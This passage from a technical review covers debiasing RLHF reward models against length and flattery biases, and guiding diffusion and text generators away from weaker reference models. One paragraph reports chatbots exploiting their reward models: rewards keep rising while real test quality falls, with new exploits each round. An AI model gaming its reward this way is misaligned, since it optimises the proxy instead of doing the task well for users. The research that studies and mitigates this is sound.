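The models so far chose from a few fixed labels. A reward model estimates how much people would like a chatbot's answer. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. If r₁ is the reward of the preferred answer and r₂ that of the rejected one, then

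p(first answer is better) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ again turns a number into a probability. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

People often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be long, and length is much easier to detect than quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 58 percent of the pairs in rm-static, a dataset of conversations collected by Anthropic. A reward model could therefore beat random guessing by counting words. Reinforcement learning then amplifies this preference. In *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng et al., 2023), a model trained to summarize texts without the penalty for drifting wrote summaries about four times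 as long as those of a model trained with it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58 percent of the time.

### How Shen and colleagues weakened the second model

To reduce this bias, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together in a product of experts. The main expert has about 7 billion parameters. The biased expert is a version of the language model BLOOMZ with 560 million parameters.

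They also add random noise to the biased expert's token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of the input text. The noise blurs the meaning of the words but leaves their number unchanged, so the biased expert can still detect length. They train the biased expert at a higher learning rate than the main expert because earlier work suggested that this favors coarse patterns. They describe the rate as typically three times the main expert's, but in the settings they list it is only 1.6 times as high.

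For a choice between two answers, a product of experts amounts to adding the two reward gaps, as in Sanh and colleagues' two-label analysis. The main expert therefore learns most from pairs in which the biased expert confidently favors the longer answer but people preferred the shorter one. (The formula in the paper instead takes the logarithm of each reward. That is impossible for negative rewards, which appear in the results, so the exact computation is unclear.)

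After training, Shen and colleagues discard the biased expert and use only the main expert's rewards for reinforcement learning. Their loss, unlike that of Clark and colleagues' mixed capacity ensembles, has no separate term that trains the biased expert to be right by itself. They rely on its small size, the noise and the learning rate to get the biased expert, rather than the main one, to learn about length.

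### Shorter answers, but mixed evidence on quality

Shen and colleagues trained the reward models on Anthropic's data and used them to train three chatbots. The table gives the average length of the answers. The unit is probably characters, since some averages exceed the 512-token limit.

| Chatbot | Test prompts | Before reinforcement learning | With ordinary reward model | With debiased reward model |
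|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | HH | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | HH | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | HH | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| BLOOMZ | rm-static | 494 | 517 | 501 |
| LLaMA | rm-static | 473 | 513 | 489 |
| Alpaca | rm-static | 532 | 721 | 617 |

HH is the full Anthropic dataset from which rm-static comes. In each row, the debiased reward model prevented 51 to 70 percent of the increase in length. Without debiasing, only Alpaca's answers became much longer.

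Human judges preferred the debiased Alpaca chatbot to the ordinary one 57.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 preferred it 59.6 percent of the time. These results suggest that the shorter answers were also somewhat better, although Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the human judges evaluated only a limited number of answers.

They also scored the answers with five reward models. The debiased chatbots scored higher than the ordinary ones in only 11 of the 30 comparisons, although they write that their method achieves higher rewards. A reward model built on the language model GPT-J gave the debiased chatbots slightly lower scores in all six of its comparisons. Lower scores don't necessarily mean worse answers, because these reward models may favor length too.

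### Did the small expert learn length?

The biased expert seems to reward length without much of what makes a longer answer better. The best evidence comes from an Alpaca chatbot trained with the biased expert alone. Its answers to the HH prompts averaged 684 characters, almost as long as those of the chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model, but their score from the GPT-J reward model fell from 0.191 to 0.148. Training with the ordinary reward model had raised that score to 0.241.

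Other results fit less well with a clean separation of length and quality. On the rm-static prompts, both debiased reward models scored this chatbot's answers higher than the debiased Alpaca chatbot's, so they evidently still rewarded much of what the biased expert rewards.

Shen and colleagues also tested biased experts of four sizes. The one with 560 million parameters picked the preferred answer in 56.4 percent of pairs, about as often as always choosing the longer answer would on rm-static. The largest, with 7.1 billion, reached 66.7 percent, so it had probably learned more than a preference for length. At every size, the main expert was less than one point more accurate than the biased one. With a strong reference, Sanh and colleagues' main model learned to avoid correct answers. Here, the main expert's accuracy instead rose slightly, from 66.9 percent with ordinary training to 67.5.

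The correlation between the main expert's reward and length also fell after training with the biased expert, from 0.39 to 0.24 for BLOOMZ but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Alpaca. Shen and colleagues don't report the correlation between the biased expert's own rewards and length, which would be a more direct check.

### Measuring length directly

Anyone who suspects that a reward model is biased by length can measure length by counting tokens. The crudest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao and colleagues found that in their reward model, the reward rose steadily only up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly.

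They found this curve with a tiny network that receives only the answer's length and learns to predict the reward from it. They first train an ordinary reward model so that it acquires the bias, then fit the tiny network to it. The reward model then continues training on the human preferences, with an added penalty:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂) + |correlation between the reward and the tiny network's prediction|

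Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the tiny network can track any bias that remains. This network is a biased reference model of the older kind, made weak by giving it only one chosen feature as input.

The table shows how often reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred answer, in percent. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

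| Method | All pairs | Pairs with the longer answer preferred | Pairs with the shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Fitted length curve | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

The fitted curve reduced the gap between the last two columns from 24 to 8 points with almost no loss in overall accuracy. Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model to label the training data for a chatbot. Its answers shrank from 254 to 174 tokens, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent. They acknowledge that removing the whole correlation may go too far, because people sometimes want long answers.

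In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared Shen and colleagues' product of experts with a simple length penalty and an ordinary reward model. They trained two chatbots with each method and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The product of experts scored 63.1 and 57.9 percent, the length penalty 61.4 and 56.5, and the ordinary reward model 63.3 and 56.9. The product of experts therefore beat the length penalty for both chatbots, but beat the ordinary reward model for only one. The comparison may be inexact, because Li, Cheng and colleagues describe the product of experts as using an extra output that predicts length, not a separate small model.

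If length is the only bias of concern, there is little reason to use a weak expert, because measuring length directly takes less work and is easier to check. A weak expert is more useful if it also learns biases that nobody has thought to measure.

### Could it absorb flattery?

Shen and colleagues' training loss does not include length. The biased expert learns from the same human preferences as the main one, so it could pick up any pattern that a small model can detect through the noise. If people often preferred answers that open with praise, the biased expert might learn that too, and training would then push the main expert less toward learning it.

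Subtler flattery is a harder case. A model must compare an answer with the prompt to recognize that the answer merely repeats the user's opinion, and the noise disrupts the information needed for that comparison. The bias would then stay in the main expert. Shen and colleagues tested only length, so we don't know whether their design reduces either kind of flattery.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no reward model trained against a reference with fewer parameters, less data or less training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a weak reward model, but as a source of labels for a stronger one. The closest work found withholds part of the input instead. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained a second copy of the model without the images and used it as the reference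 model in the weighting from *Learning from Failure*, which gives more weight to pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. They discard the text-only model after training.

On test data from the same source, the text-only models were on average only 1.2 points less accurate than models that saw the images. They remained accurate when the test pairs were balanced for length, so length was not the only cue they had learned. In one dataset, the creators had made the rejected answers by inserting false details. Without anyone having to identify the bias, the text-only model learned to treat details irrelevant to the question as a sign of a bad answer.

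With the new weights, average accuracy on data from other sources rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on data from the same source fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. This is good evidence that a deliberately weakened reward model can learn a bias that nobody has named. But removing images would not isolate flattery, because flattery is in the text, along with most of what makes an answer good.

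### Methods without a weak model

Most of the newer methods need someone to specify the bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) looks for neurons whose activity correlates with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, the method replaces the activity of these neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, with its median value.

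The effects were small. The accuracy of the two reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, rose by less than 0.2 points. One of the models was weak on pairs where the shorter answer is better, and the method raised its accuracy on them only from 77.9 to 78.0 percent, while a length penalty raised it to 85.1. Chatbots trained with the edited reward models usually had higher win rates, even after correcting for length, but their answers were about as long as before. The length penalty produced shorter answers and did better on the length-corrected win rate, but often lowered the uncorrected win rate.

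*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. It specifies the bias with 500 pairs of answers that have the same wording but differ in whether they use formatting such as headings and bold text. It then switches off the ten components that respond most consistently to the formatting. Across six reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The edit requires no retraining, but each bias requires a suitable set of pairs.

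Examples can also specify a bias during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) fine-tunes reward models on answers rewritten to change their length, jargon or vagueness. Skew toward long answers fell from 60.1 to 45.2 percent, compared with 33.7 percent for people. Skew toward jargon fell from 47.5 to about 23 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for people. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on chosen test sets, which define the bias to remove, and then retrains with new weights.

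The information-theoretic method of Li, Cheng and colleagues requires a label for the bias on every training pair, such as whether the preferred answer is the longer one. It aims to maximize

I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(predicted preference; bias label)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In practice, a small classifier tries to guess the bias label from the reward model's internal representations, and training makes this harder. Unlike a correlation, mutual information also captures relationships that aren't straight lines. The method scored 66.2 and 59.3 percent in the benchmark comparison above, the best averages of all the methods tested. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, however, so most of the length bias may remain.

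Li, Cheng and colleagues also tested a simple form of flattery. They put "Yes, you are right." in front of one answer in 80 percent of the training pairs, and in 70 percent of those pairs the answer with the phrase was the preferred one. When they added the phrase to the rejected answers in the test data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4 to 79.7 percent, while their method's fell from 87.2 to 86.2. InfoRM, an earlier information-theoretic method, fell from 86.4 to 84.0, so it avoided most of the loss without using bias labels, at least for a fixed phrase. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes InfoRM as a general way to filter out features that are irrelevant to the preferences.

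That filter can remove only what the preference data show to be irrelevant. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) make this limit precise in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors produce each answer, and they try to recover only the factors that should determine the reward. If the bias is known, a measurable stand-in for it, such as length, can separate these factors from the misleading ones. If the bias is unknown, they can still recover the right factors when several people label the data, provided that everyone responds to all of those factors and no misleading factor influences everyone. The proof also assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the factors. If every labeler likes flattery, the method can't distinguish it from a real reason to prefer an answer. Their experiments cover only known biases.

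*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the internal representation in two and computes the reward from only one part. A second output predicts the reward from the other part, and training removes the information that would make this prediction accurate. The method doesn't seem to need a label for each bias. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on mathematics and dialogue, and analyzes length and flattery separately.

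*RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to identify the biases automatically. It generates explanations for a reward model's choices and keeps those that appear unrelated to quality. It then rewrites rejected answers to include each suspected feature and fine-tunes the reward model to keep rejecting the rewritten answers. The method can find a bias nobody had listed, but it still requires a judgment of what counts as quality.

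Even a complete list of current biases may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers recorded how a chatbot exploited its reward model and trained a new reward model on those examples. As with the first chatbot, the next one's rewards kept rising while its score on a separate test rose and then fell. Most of its exploits were new.

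## Steering image and text generation away from a weaker model

In the experiments so far, researchers use the reference model to influence how the main model trains, then discard the reference. To generate images or text, they can instead run the reference alongside the trained main model and, at each step, shift the output away from the reference's prediction.

The weak reference models in this section show the general faults of a small or undertrained generator, such as malformed objects or repetitive sentences. Most are not built to capture a dataset bias such as word overlap.

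### Autoguidance

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, developers add random noise to real images, and a network called a denoiser learns to predict the original image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen steps, each toward the denoiser's current prediction. Many different images could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is their average. This average is blurry at first and becomes sharper as the noise decreases.

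Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, run two denoisers on the same noisy image and combine their predictions:

D = w · D1 + (1 − w) · D0

Here D1 is the main model's prediction, D0 is the reference model's, and w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1, the result is the main model's prediction. Above 1, guidance moves the result past the main model's prediction, away from the reference's. Guidance has no effect where the two predictions are equal. For example, if the main model predicts a brightness of 0.6 for a pixel and the reference predicts 0.5, the result with w = 2 is 2 · 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.

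The formula comes from an older method, classifier-free guidance, which most image generators use. Its reference is usually the same network without the class label or text prompt. This makes images look better and match the prompt more closely, but also makes them less varied. Karras and colleagues argue that quality improves because the network is worse without the label, since it has to cover every kind of image and only a small part of its training covers that task. They therefore kept the label and made the reference worse by using a smaller network, training it less, or both. They call this autoguidance.

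Later measurements support their view of the older method. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) applied classifier-free guidance at different noise levels. At high noise, the difference between the two predictions was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance made the images worse. At lower noise, the difference was smaller than the model's own error, and guidance improved the image-quality score by 4 to 10 percent.

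Karras and colleagues attribute the benefit of a weak reference to the way diffusion models fail. Training heavily penalizes a model for giving a real image too little probability, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes generates images unlike any real one. A weaker reference model spreads its probability even more widely. Moving an image toward where the main model's probability is high relative to the reference's therefore tends to bring it back toward real images.

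"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" illustrates the difference between classifier-free guidance and autoguidance with points on a plane that form thin, branching shapes. Without guidance, a small diffusion model placed many points outside the branches. Classifier-free guidance removed these outliers but left whole branches empty. Autoguidance also removed the outliers, but it kept the branches.

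The method's premise is that a weaker version of the same model makes roughly the same errors in the same places, only larger. Nobody has to identify these errors in advance.

### Which kinds of weakening helped

Karras and colleagues evaluated the method on ImageNet with EDM2, a family of diffusion models in several sizes. Their main measure was FID, which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real images. FID reflects both quality and variety, and lower scores are better.

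| Guidance | Small model, 512 × 512 pixels | Largest model, 512 × 512 pixels | Small model, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.58 |
| Classifier-free | 2.23 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Classifier-free, at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 1.40 | – |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.01 |

The scores of 1.25 and 1.01 were records at the time. Autoguidance also works for models that generate images without labels, where classifier-free guidance is impossible. In that setting, it lowered the small model's FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

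The best reference for the small model at 512 × 512 pixels was one size smaller and was trained on a sixteenth as many images. FID was 1.51 when Karras and colleagues only shortened the reference's training and 2.13 when they only made it smaller, so most of the benefit came from shorter training. The exact amount of training mattered little, since half as much was almost as good and twice as much was slightly worse. A reference two sizes smaller still beat one of the same size, but the results then depended more on the choice of w.

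Training the reference on less data did not seem to help. Utama and colleagues had found the opposite for BERT, where training on a small sample worked better than a brief pass through more data. The two uses may need different kinds of error, since reweighting a classifier's examples requires confident mistakes, while autoguidance uses only the difference between two predictions. A diffusion model trained on few images may also memorize them, a fault the main model does not share.

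Karras and colleagues searched for the settings with the lowest FID, and autoguidance had one more setting to tune than the older methods. In EDM2, the final model is a moving average of the network's weights over the last part of training. Karras and colleagues chose the length of this average separately for the main model and the reference model. With the same length for both, FID was 1.53, still better than with either form of classifier-free guidance.

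Training the reference added 3.6 percent to the compute used to train the small model and about 11 percent for the largest. The main obstacle to using the method with published text-to-image generators is that developers rarely release early copies, so Karras and colleagues guided the extra-large version of one generator, DeepFloyd IF, with its medium version. In their sample images, classifier-free guidance pushed the picture toward a standard depiction, while autoguidance kept more of its style and detail, though they did not measure this difference.

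### The compatibility experiment

To test the premise, Karras and colleagues took a good model with an FID of 2.56 and damaged it either with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units, or by adding extra noise to its input images. For each method, they made a main model and a reference model with twice as much damage.

| Damage (main model / reference) | Main model alone | Reference alone | Main model with guidance | Best w |
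|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout (5% / 10%) | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 | 2.25 |
| Extra input noise (10% / 20%) | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

When both models were damaged with dropout, or both with input noise, guidance by the more damaged one returned FID to about that of the undamaged model. When one was damaged with dropout and the other with input noise, guidance did not help, regardless of which model had which damage, and the best setting was w = 1, which ignores the reference.

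The best values of w are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If the main model's error is e and the reference's error is 2e in the same direction, the error of the combination is

w · e + (1 − w) · 2e = (2 − w) · e

which is zero at w = 2. If the reference's error is unrelated to the main model's, subtracting the reference removes nothing and adds a new error.

This is good evidence that guidance can cancel an error that both models share. But Karras and colleagues introduced the shared error themselves, so the experiment can't show that a smaller, separately trained model shares the errors of a real main model. They also warn against using such damage in practice. Damaging an intact main model to make a reference did not work at all, and they had no success pairing a main model stored at reduced precision with a reference at even lower precision.

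*In-situ Autoguidance* (Gu and Hou, 2025) uses dropout to avoid training a second model. At each step, it runs the same network once normally and once with 10 percent dropout, and treats the second prediction as the reference. Gu and Hou call dropout the ultimate form of compatible damage because both predictions come from the same weights.

Gu and Hou present the method as a strong baseline that requires nothing extra, but it still runs the network twice at every step and didn't improve the images on either of two quality measures. FID was 2.57, compared with 2.56 without guidance and 1.34 with autoguidance. FD-DINOv2, a similar measure that uses a newer network to compare images, worsened from 68.64 to 90.05. The compatibility experiment explains the failure, since a network that normally runs without dropout doesn't have the errors that dropout causes. The guidance may also have been too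 strong. As written, their formula corresponds to w between 2 and 4 in the notation above, so they didn't try weaker guidance.

### Contrastive decoding for text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If one always takes the most probable token, the text becomes repetitive. If one draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, it tends to drift off topic. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, instead look for tokens that a large model considers much more probable than a small one does:

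score = log p_large(token) − log p_small(token)

Their main model was OPT with 13 billion parameters, and the reference was the 125-million-parameter version. Neither needed further training. Both models tend to repeat themselves, but the small one does so more, so the subtraction lowers the score of repetitive tokens. In one example, the text had already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the large model gave both words a high probability again. It gave a correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but after the subtraction "1961" scored well above both words.

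The score is closely related to autoguidance. Applied to log probabilities, the formula with w becomes

log p_large + (w − 1) · (log p_large − log p_small)

As w increases, the difference in parentheses dominates. Contrastive decoding keeps only that difference, which amounts to extremely strong guidance, so it needs a safeguard. Li, Holtzman and colleagues consider only tokens to which the large model assigns at least a tenth of the probability of its top choice.

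Without this cut-off, the score can favor absurd tokens and penalize obvious ones. In the Hawaii example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model's was almost 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" scored highest. When a text contains "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so "orn" scores almost zero and worse continuations can score higher. The cut-off removes "NetMessage" from the candidates in the first case and leaves "orn" as the only candidate in the second.

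The second failure resembles what Sanh and colleagues found with BERT, where larger reference models led the main model to avoid correct answers. A small language model also gets much of grammar and common sense right. The cut-off protects this shared knowledge wherever the large model is confident, so the reference can have strengths as well as faults.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues tested the method by having it continue news, Wikipedia articles and stories from their first 32 words. Human judges chose its text as more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws at random from the more probable tokens, and 6.4 times as often as text from typical decoding, which is designed for varied text. However, its text was somewhat less varied. On stories, with a main model of 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 0.83 on a diversity measure based on repeated phrases,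 compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling. With 13 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 0.89 and 0.93.

The gain in coherence comes only partly from the small model's size. Li, Holtzman and colleagues also limited how much of the preceding text the model received, and they count this among the reasons for the gain. A model that isn't given the prompt can't stay on topic, so subtracting its predictions favors tokens that fit the prompt. The hypothesis-only models of 2018 were weakened in the same way.

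The method worked better when the two models differed more in size, so the smallest model in each family served as the reference. But a reference can be too weak. Using models that only count short sequences of words made the text worse, because they make too many errors that the large model doesn't.

*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) later extended the method to reasoning. With contrastive decoding, LLaMA-65B outperformed LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It also made fewer abstract reasoning errors and copied less of the question into its answers. Copying is a simple strategy that one would expect from a small model, so this result fits the idea of subtracting a weak model's habits. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether current ones would benefit.

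According to *RAST* (2025), researchers have also used contrastive decoding for translation, answers based on retrieved documents, and cases where sources of knowledge conflict. *RAST* compares a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning with the same model before that training. The earlier model serves as the reference, so the reference is weak in one specific skill but otherwise much like the main model.

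The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a variant that improves reasoning without a separate small model. It uses dropout and reduced precision instead, neither of which gave Karras and colleagues a useful reference model for images. The variant also puts contrasting examples of reasoning in the prompt, so the improvement may not come from weakening the model.

### Does the weak model make the same errors?

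Backour and colleagues tested the premise of autoguidance on undamaged models. They used the small EDM2 model as the main model and a still smaller one, with an eighth of the training, as the reference. Karras and colleagues set their record at 64 × 64 pixels with this type of pair. Because the ideal prediction is unknown, Backour and colleagues used the prediction of a much larger EDM2 model in its place. They added noise to 10,000 real images and compared each model's prediction with the larger model's.

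The reference repeated only about 60 percent of the main model's errors and added about as much error in unrelated directions. If it had made the same errors in a larger form, it would have repeated more than 100 percent of them. The combination closest to the ideal was at w = 0.75, which averages the two models instead of moving away from the weaker one.

FID, however, was best at w = 1.7. At that strength, the guided prediction was more than twice as far from the ideal as the main model's, and even further than the reference's. Guidance therefore made each prediction less accurate while improving the finished images. Backour and colleagues found the same in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model with classifier-free guidance. The model's published guidance strength raised the prediction error at every step, by up to four times.

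The stand-in was imperfect, but this is unlikely to change the conclusion. When they averaged three models to get a better one, the shared part of the error fell to between 29 and 54 percent. A more serious limitation is that they measured errors on real images with added noise. Karras and colleagues say the problem occurs in unlikely images that arise during generation, and the two models' errors may be more alike there.

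### Guidance in both directions

Backour and colleagues propose that guidance restores missing variation. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is 0.5, a gray that occurs in neither case. Such averages vary less than real images do. A generator could make up for this by taking infinitely many steps, but in practice it takes only a few dozen.

The difference between two imperfect models can supply the missing variation. During training, a network sees only some of the clean images that could lie behind a given noisy one. Backour and colleagues treat the main model's prediction as the average of m₁ such images and the reference's as the average of a smaller number, m₀. If V is the variance of the possible images and the two models trained independently, the combined prediction has

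variance = V · [w² / m₁ + (1 − w)² / m₀]

The variance returns to its full value when the expression in brackets equals 1. With m₁ = 8 and m₀ = 2, this happens at w = 2, where the two terms are 0.5 each, and at w = −0.4, where they are 0.02 and 0.98. The variance is smallest at w = 0.8, which fits the finding that an average of the two models gives the most accurate prediction.

With a negative w, guidance starts from the reference and moves away from the main model. Under this account, guidance should therefore be able to work in both directions. If guidance worked only by cancelling errors, it should help only when moving away from the model with the larger errors.

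They tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, two text-to-image models trained on different images. Guiding either model away from the other improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, while every mixture of the two was worse than either alone. Guidance also helped in both directions for two other pairs, each with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the stronger model. Guiding the weaker model away from the stronger one made it at least as good as the stronger one.

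Guiding two EDM2 models away from each other improved their FID by about 0.4 and 0.2 points, even though they differed only in their random seed. This gain disappeared when the moving average of the weights covered a longer part of training, which removes much of the random variation between runs. The guided models also never beat the unguided ones with the longer average, so guidance was compensating for noise that averaging removes with less computation.

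These results are hard to explain by error correction alone. But not every pair of models gains in both directions, and Backour and colleagues do not establish what distinguishes the pairs that do.

The kind of variation also matters. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adding the same amount of variance in the form of random noise that ignored the image worsened FID from 21.2 without guidance to at least 31.7. The difference between two models is more useful because it is largest where the noisy image leaves the content uncertain.

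Their account also gives a rule for choosing w from a few hundred example images. Across eleven published generators of images, video, sound and motion, the rule's value differed from the developers' by a median of 12 percent. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rule gave 7.44, compared with the published value of 7.5. All eleven generators, however, use classifier-free guidance.

The rule did much worse for autoguidance. For the largest EDM2 model, it gave w = 9.45, whereas Karras and colleagues had tuned w to 2.05. In a test with 10,000 images, FID rose from 4.41 at the tuned value to 30.20 at the rule's. Backour and colleagues point out that FID may not reflect what people prefer. In their informal study of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 41 raters preferred images generated at the rule's value to those at the FID-tuned one. They ran no such study for ImageNet, where the share of generated images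 that resemble real ones also fell, from 75 to 43 percent. The guidance was probably too strong. Missing variance may explain why guidance can help without correcting errors, but it doesn't yet predict how much autoguidance to use.

When the reference is an early copy of the main model, the two share some random errors, which cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. This leaves a smaller difference, so the guidance weight w has to be larger. When the copy had three quarters of the main model's training, the best w was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as for a reference from a separate run. With a quarter or less, the best w was the same for both kinds of reference, so by this measure a very early copy is about as independent of the main model as a separately trained one.

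### Building the correction into the main model

Autoguidance needs both networks during generation. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, use the weak model during training instead and then discard it. An ordinary denoiser learns to predict the clean image x. In SWIFT, it learns to predict

target = x + α · (x − D0)

where D0 is the prediction of a frozen weak model for the same noisy image. If a pixel's true brightness is 0.6, the weak model predicts 0.5 and α is 0.4, the target is 0.64. The main model thus learns to go slightly past the truth wherever the weak model falls short of it. In most of the ImageNet experiments, the weak model had about a quarter of the main model's parameters and half its training time.

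With α fixed at 0.4, this lowered FID by 16 to 49 percent in all 18 configurations of one ImageNet benchmark. The table compares the method with autoguidance for four of them. The configurations differ in how they represent images, and PixNerd works directly on pixels.

| Configuration | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, autoguidance | SWIFT | SWIFT, autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
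| SD-VAE | 5.49 | 2.16 | 3.77 | 1.95 |
| Qwen-VAE | 4.94 | 1.79 | 3.23 | 1.62 |
| PixNerd | 20.37 | 4.02 | 10.31 | 3.77 |

SWIFT alone was never as good as autoguidance alone, although it came close with DINOv2-B and does not need a second network during generation. Combining the two methods worked best. In a larger model, RAEv2, SWIFT reduced FID from 1.56 to 1.15 without guidance. With guidance from a weaker output inside the same network, FID was 0.99 after SWIFT and 1.04 after ordinary training. SWIFT also lowered the best guidance strength from 1.78 to 1.20, as one would expect if the model had already learned some of the correction.

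Using the weak model adds about 9 percent to the computation of each epoch, and training it takes the equivalent of about 10 epochs. With DINOv2-B, SWIFT still achieved a better result than ordinary training with less total computation. It reached an FID of 1.50 after 120 epochs, while ordinary training got no lower than 1.53 in 320 epochs.

The weak model's size again affects the results. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, FID (lower is better) was 2.58 when the weak model was as wide as the main model and 1.60 when it was half as wide. Results quickly worsened with much smaller weak models. In contrastive decoding, however, the smallest available language model worked best, though it is still far more capable than a model that counts word sequences.

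He, Shen and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from compensating for unfinished training. Suppose a network has learned 80 percent of some pattern by the end of training, and the weak model learned 50 percent of it. With α = 0.4, the target contains 1 + 0.4 · (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 times the pattern, and 80 percent of that is 0.96, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than the 0.8 from ordinary training. With α above 1, the result would overshoot by more than ordinary training falls short. They prove that some positive α always reduces the prediction error in an idealized setting where both models learn the same way from unlimited data and the weak one stops earlier.

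In that setting, the weak model's errors are larger versions of the main model's. Backour and colleagues' measurements suggest that this is only partly true of real, separately trained models. The theorem is also about prediction error, and He, Shen and colleagues note that it doesn't directly imply a lower FID. Guidance can improve images while making predictions worse, so the lower FID doesn't show that the predictions became more accurate.

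Another way to get a worse model is to continue training a good one on its own output. Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, build on two methods that do this, SIMS and Neon. Such training normally degrades an image generator, adding artifacts and reducing variety. Neon uses the damage as a direction to avoid. It fine-tunes a copy of the generator on generated images and then moves each of the original weights the opposite way:

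new weight = (1 + w) · original weight − w · fine-tuned weight

If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and w is 1, the new weight is 0.48. The result is a single model, as with SWIFT, and the method needs no new real images. The reference is weak because of additional training on bad data, rather than too little data, size or training.

Batsell and colleagues made the reference worse on purpose. A generator turns random numbers into an image, and small changes in those numbers affect the image more in some directions than in others. They exaggerated the strongest direction in each generated image before fine-tuning the copy on those images. This improved Neon's results across several one-step image generators. Adding random noise of the same size helped less in their test, so the improvement doesn't come merely from having a worse reference. Exaggerating too much reduced the benefit.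 In one generator, FID was best when they moved about a fifth of the variation from the other directions into the strongest one, and it got worse when they moved more.

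## Why a weak model's errors are not all bias

A weak model can fail on an example because it is hard, mislabeled, or from a rare class, but researchers who use a biased reference model usually treat its errors as bias-conflicting examples. The cause of an error affects whether giving the example extra weight helps the main model. Extra weight often helps with a rare class, as it did with waterbirds on water, and may do no harm with hard examples, but with mislabeled examples it teaches the main model wrong answers.

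### How many errors mark a conflict with the bias

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples with two possible labels, 5 percent of the examples are bias-conflicting, and the reference model follows the bias 95 percent of the time. The model gets 475 of the 500 bias-conflicting examples wrong. It also departs from the bias on 5 percent of the 9,500 bias-aligned examples, which adds another 475 errors, so only half of the error set conflicts with the bias.

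Garg and colleagues derive the general formula from Bayes' rule. If s is the share of bias-conflicting examples and e is how often the reference departs from the bias, then

bias-conflicting share of the error set = (1 − e) · s / [(1 − e) · s + e · (1 − s)]

The share is above one half only if e is smaller than s, so when conflicts are rarer, the reference has to follow the bias more strictly. With s still at 5 percent, the share is 72 percent when e is 2 percent and 32 percent when e is 10 percent.

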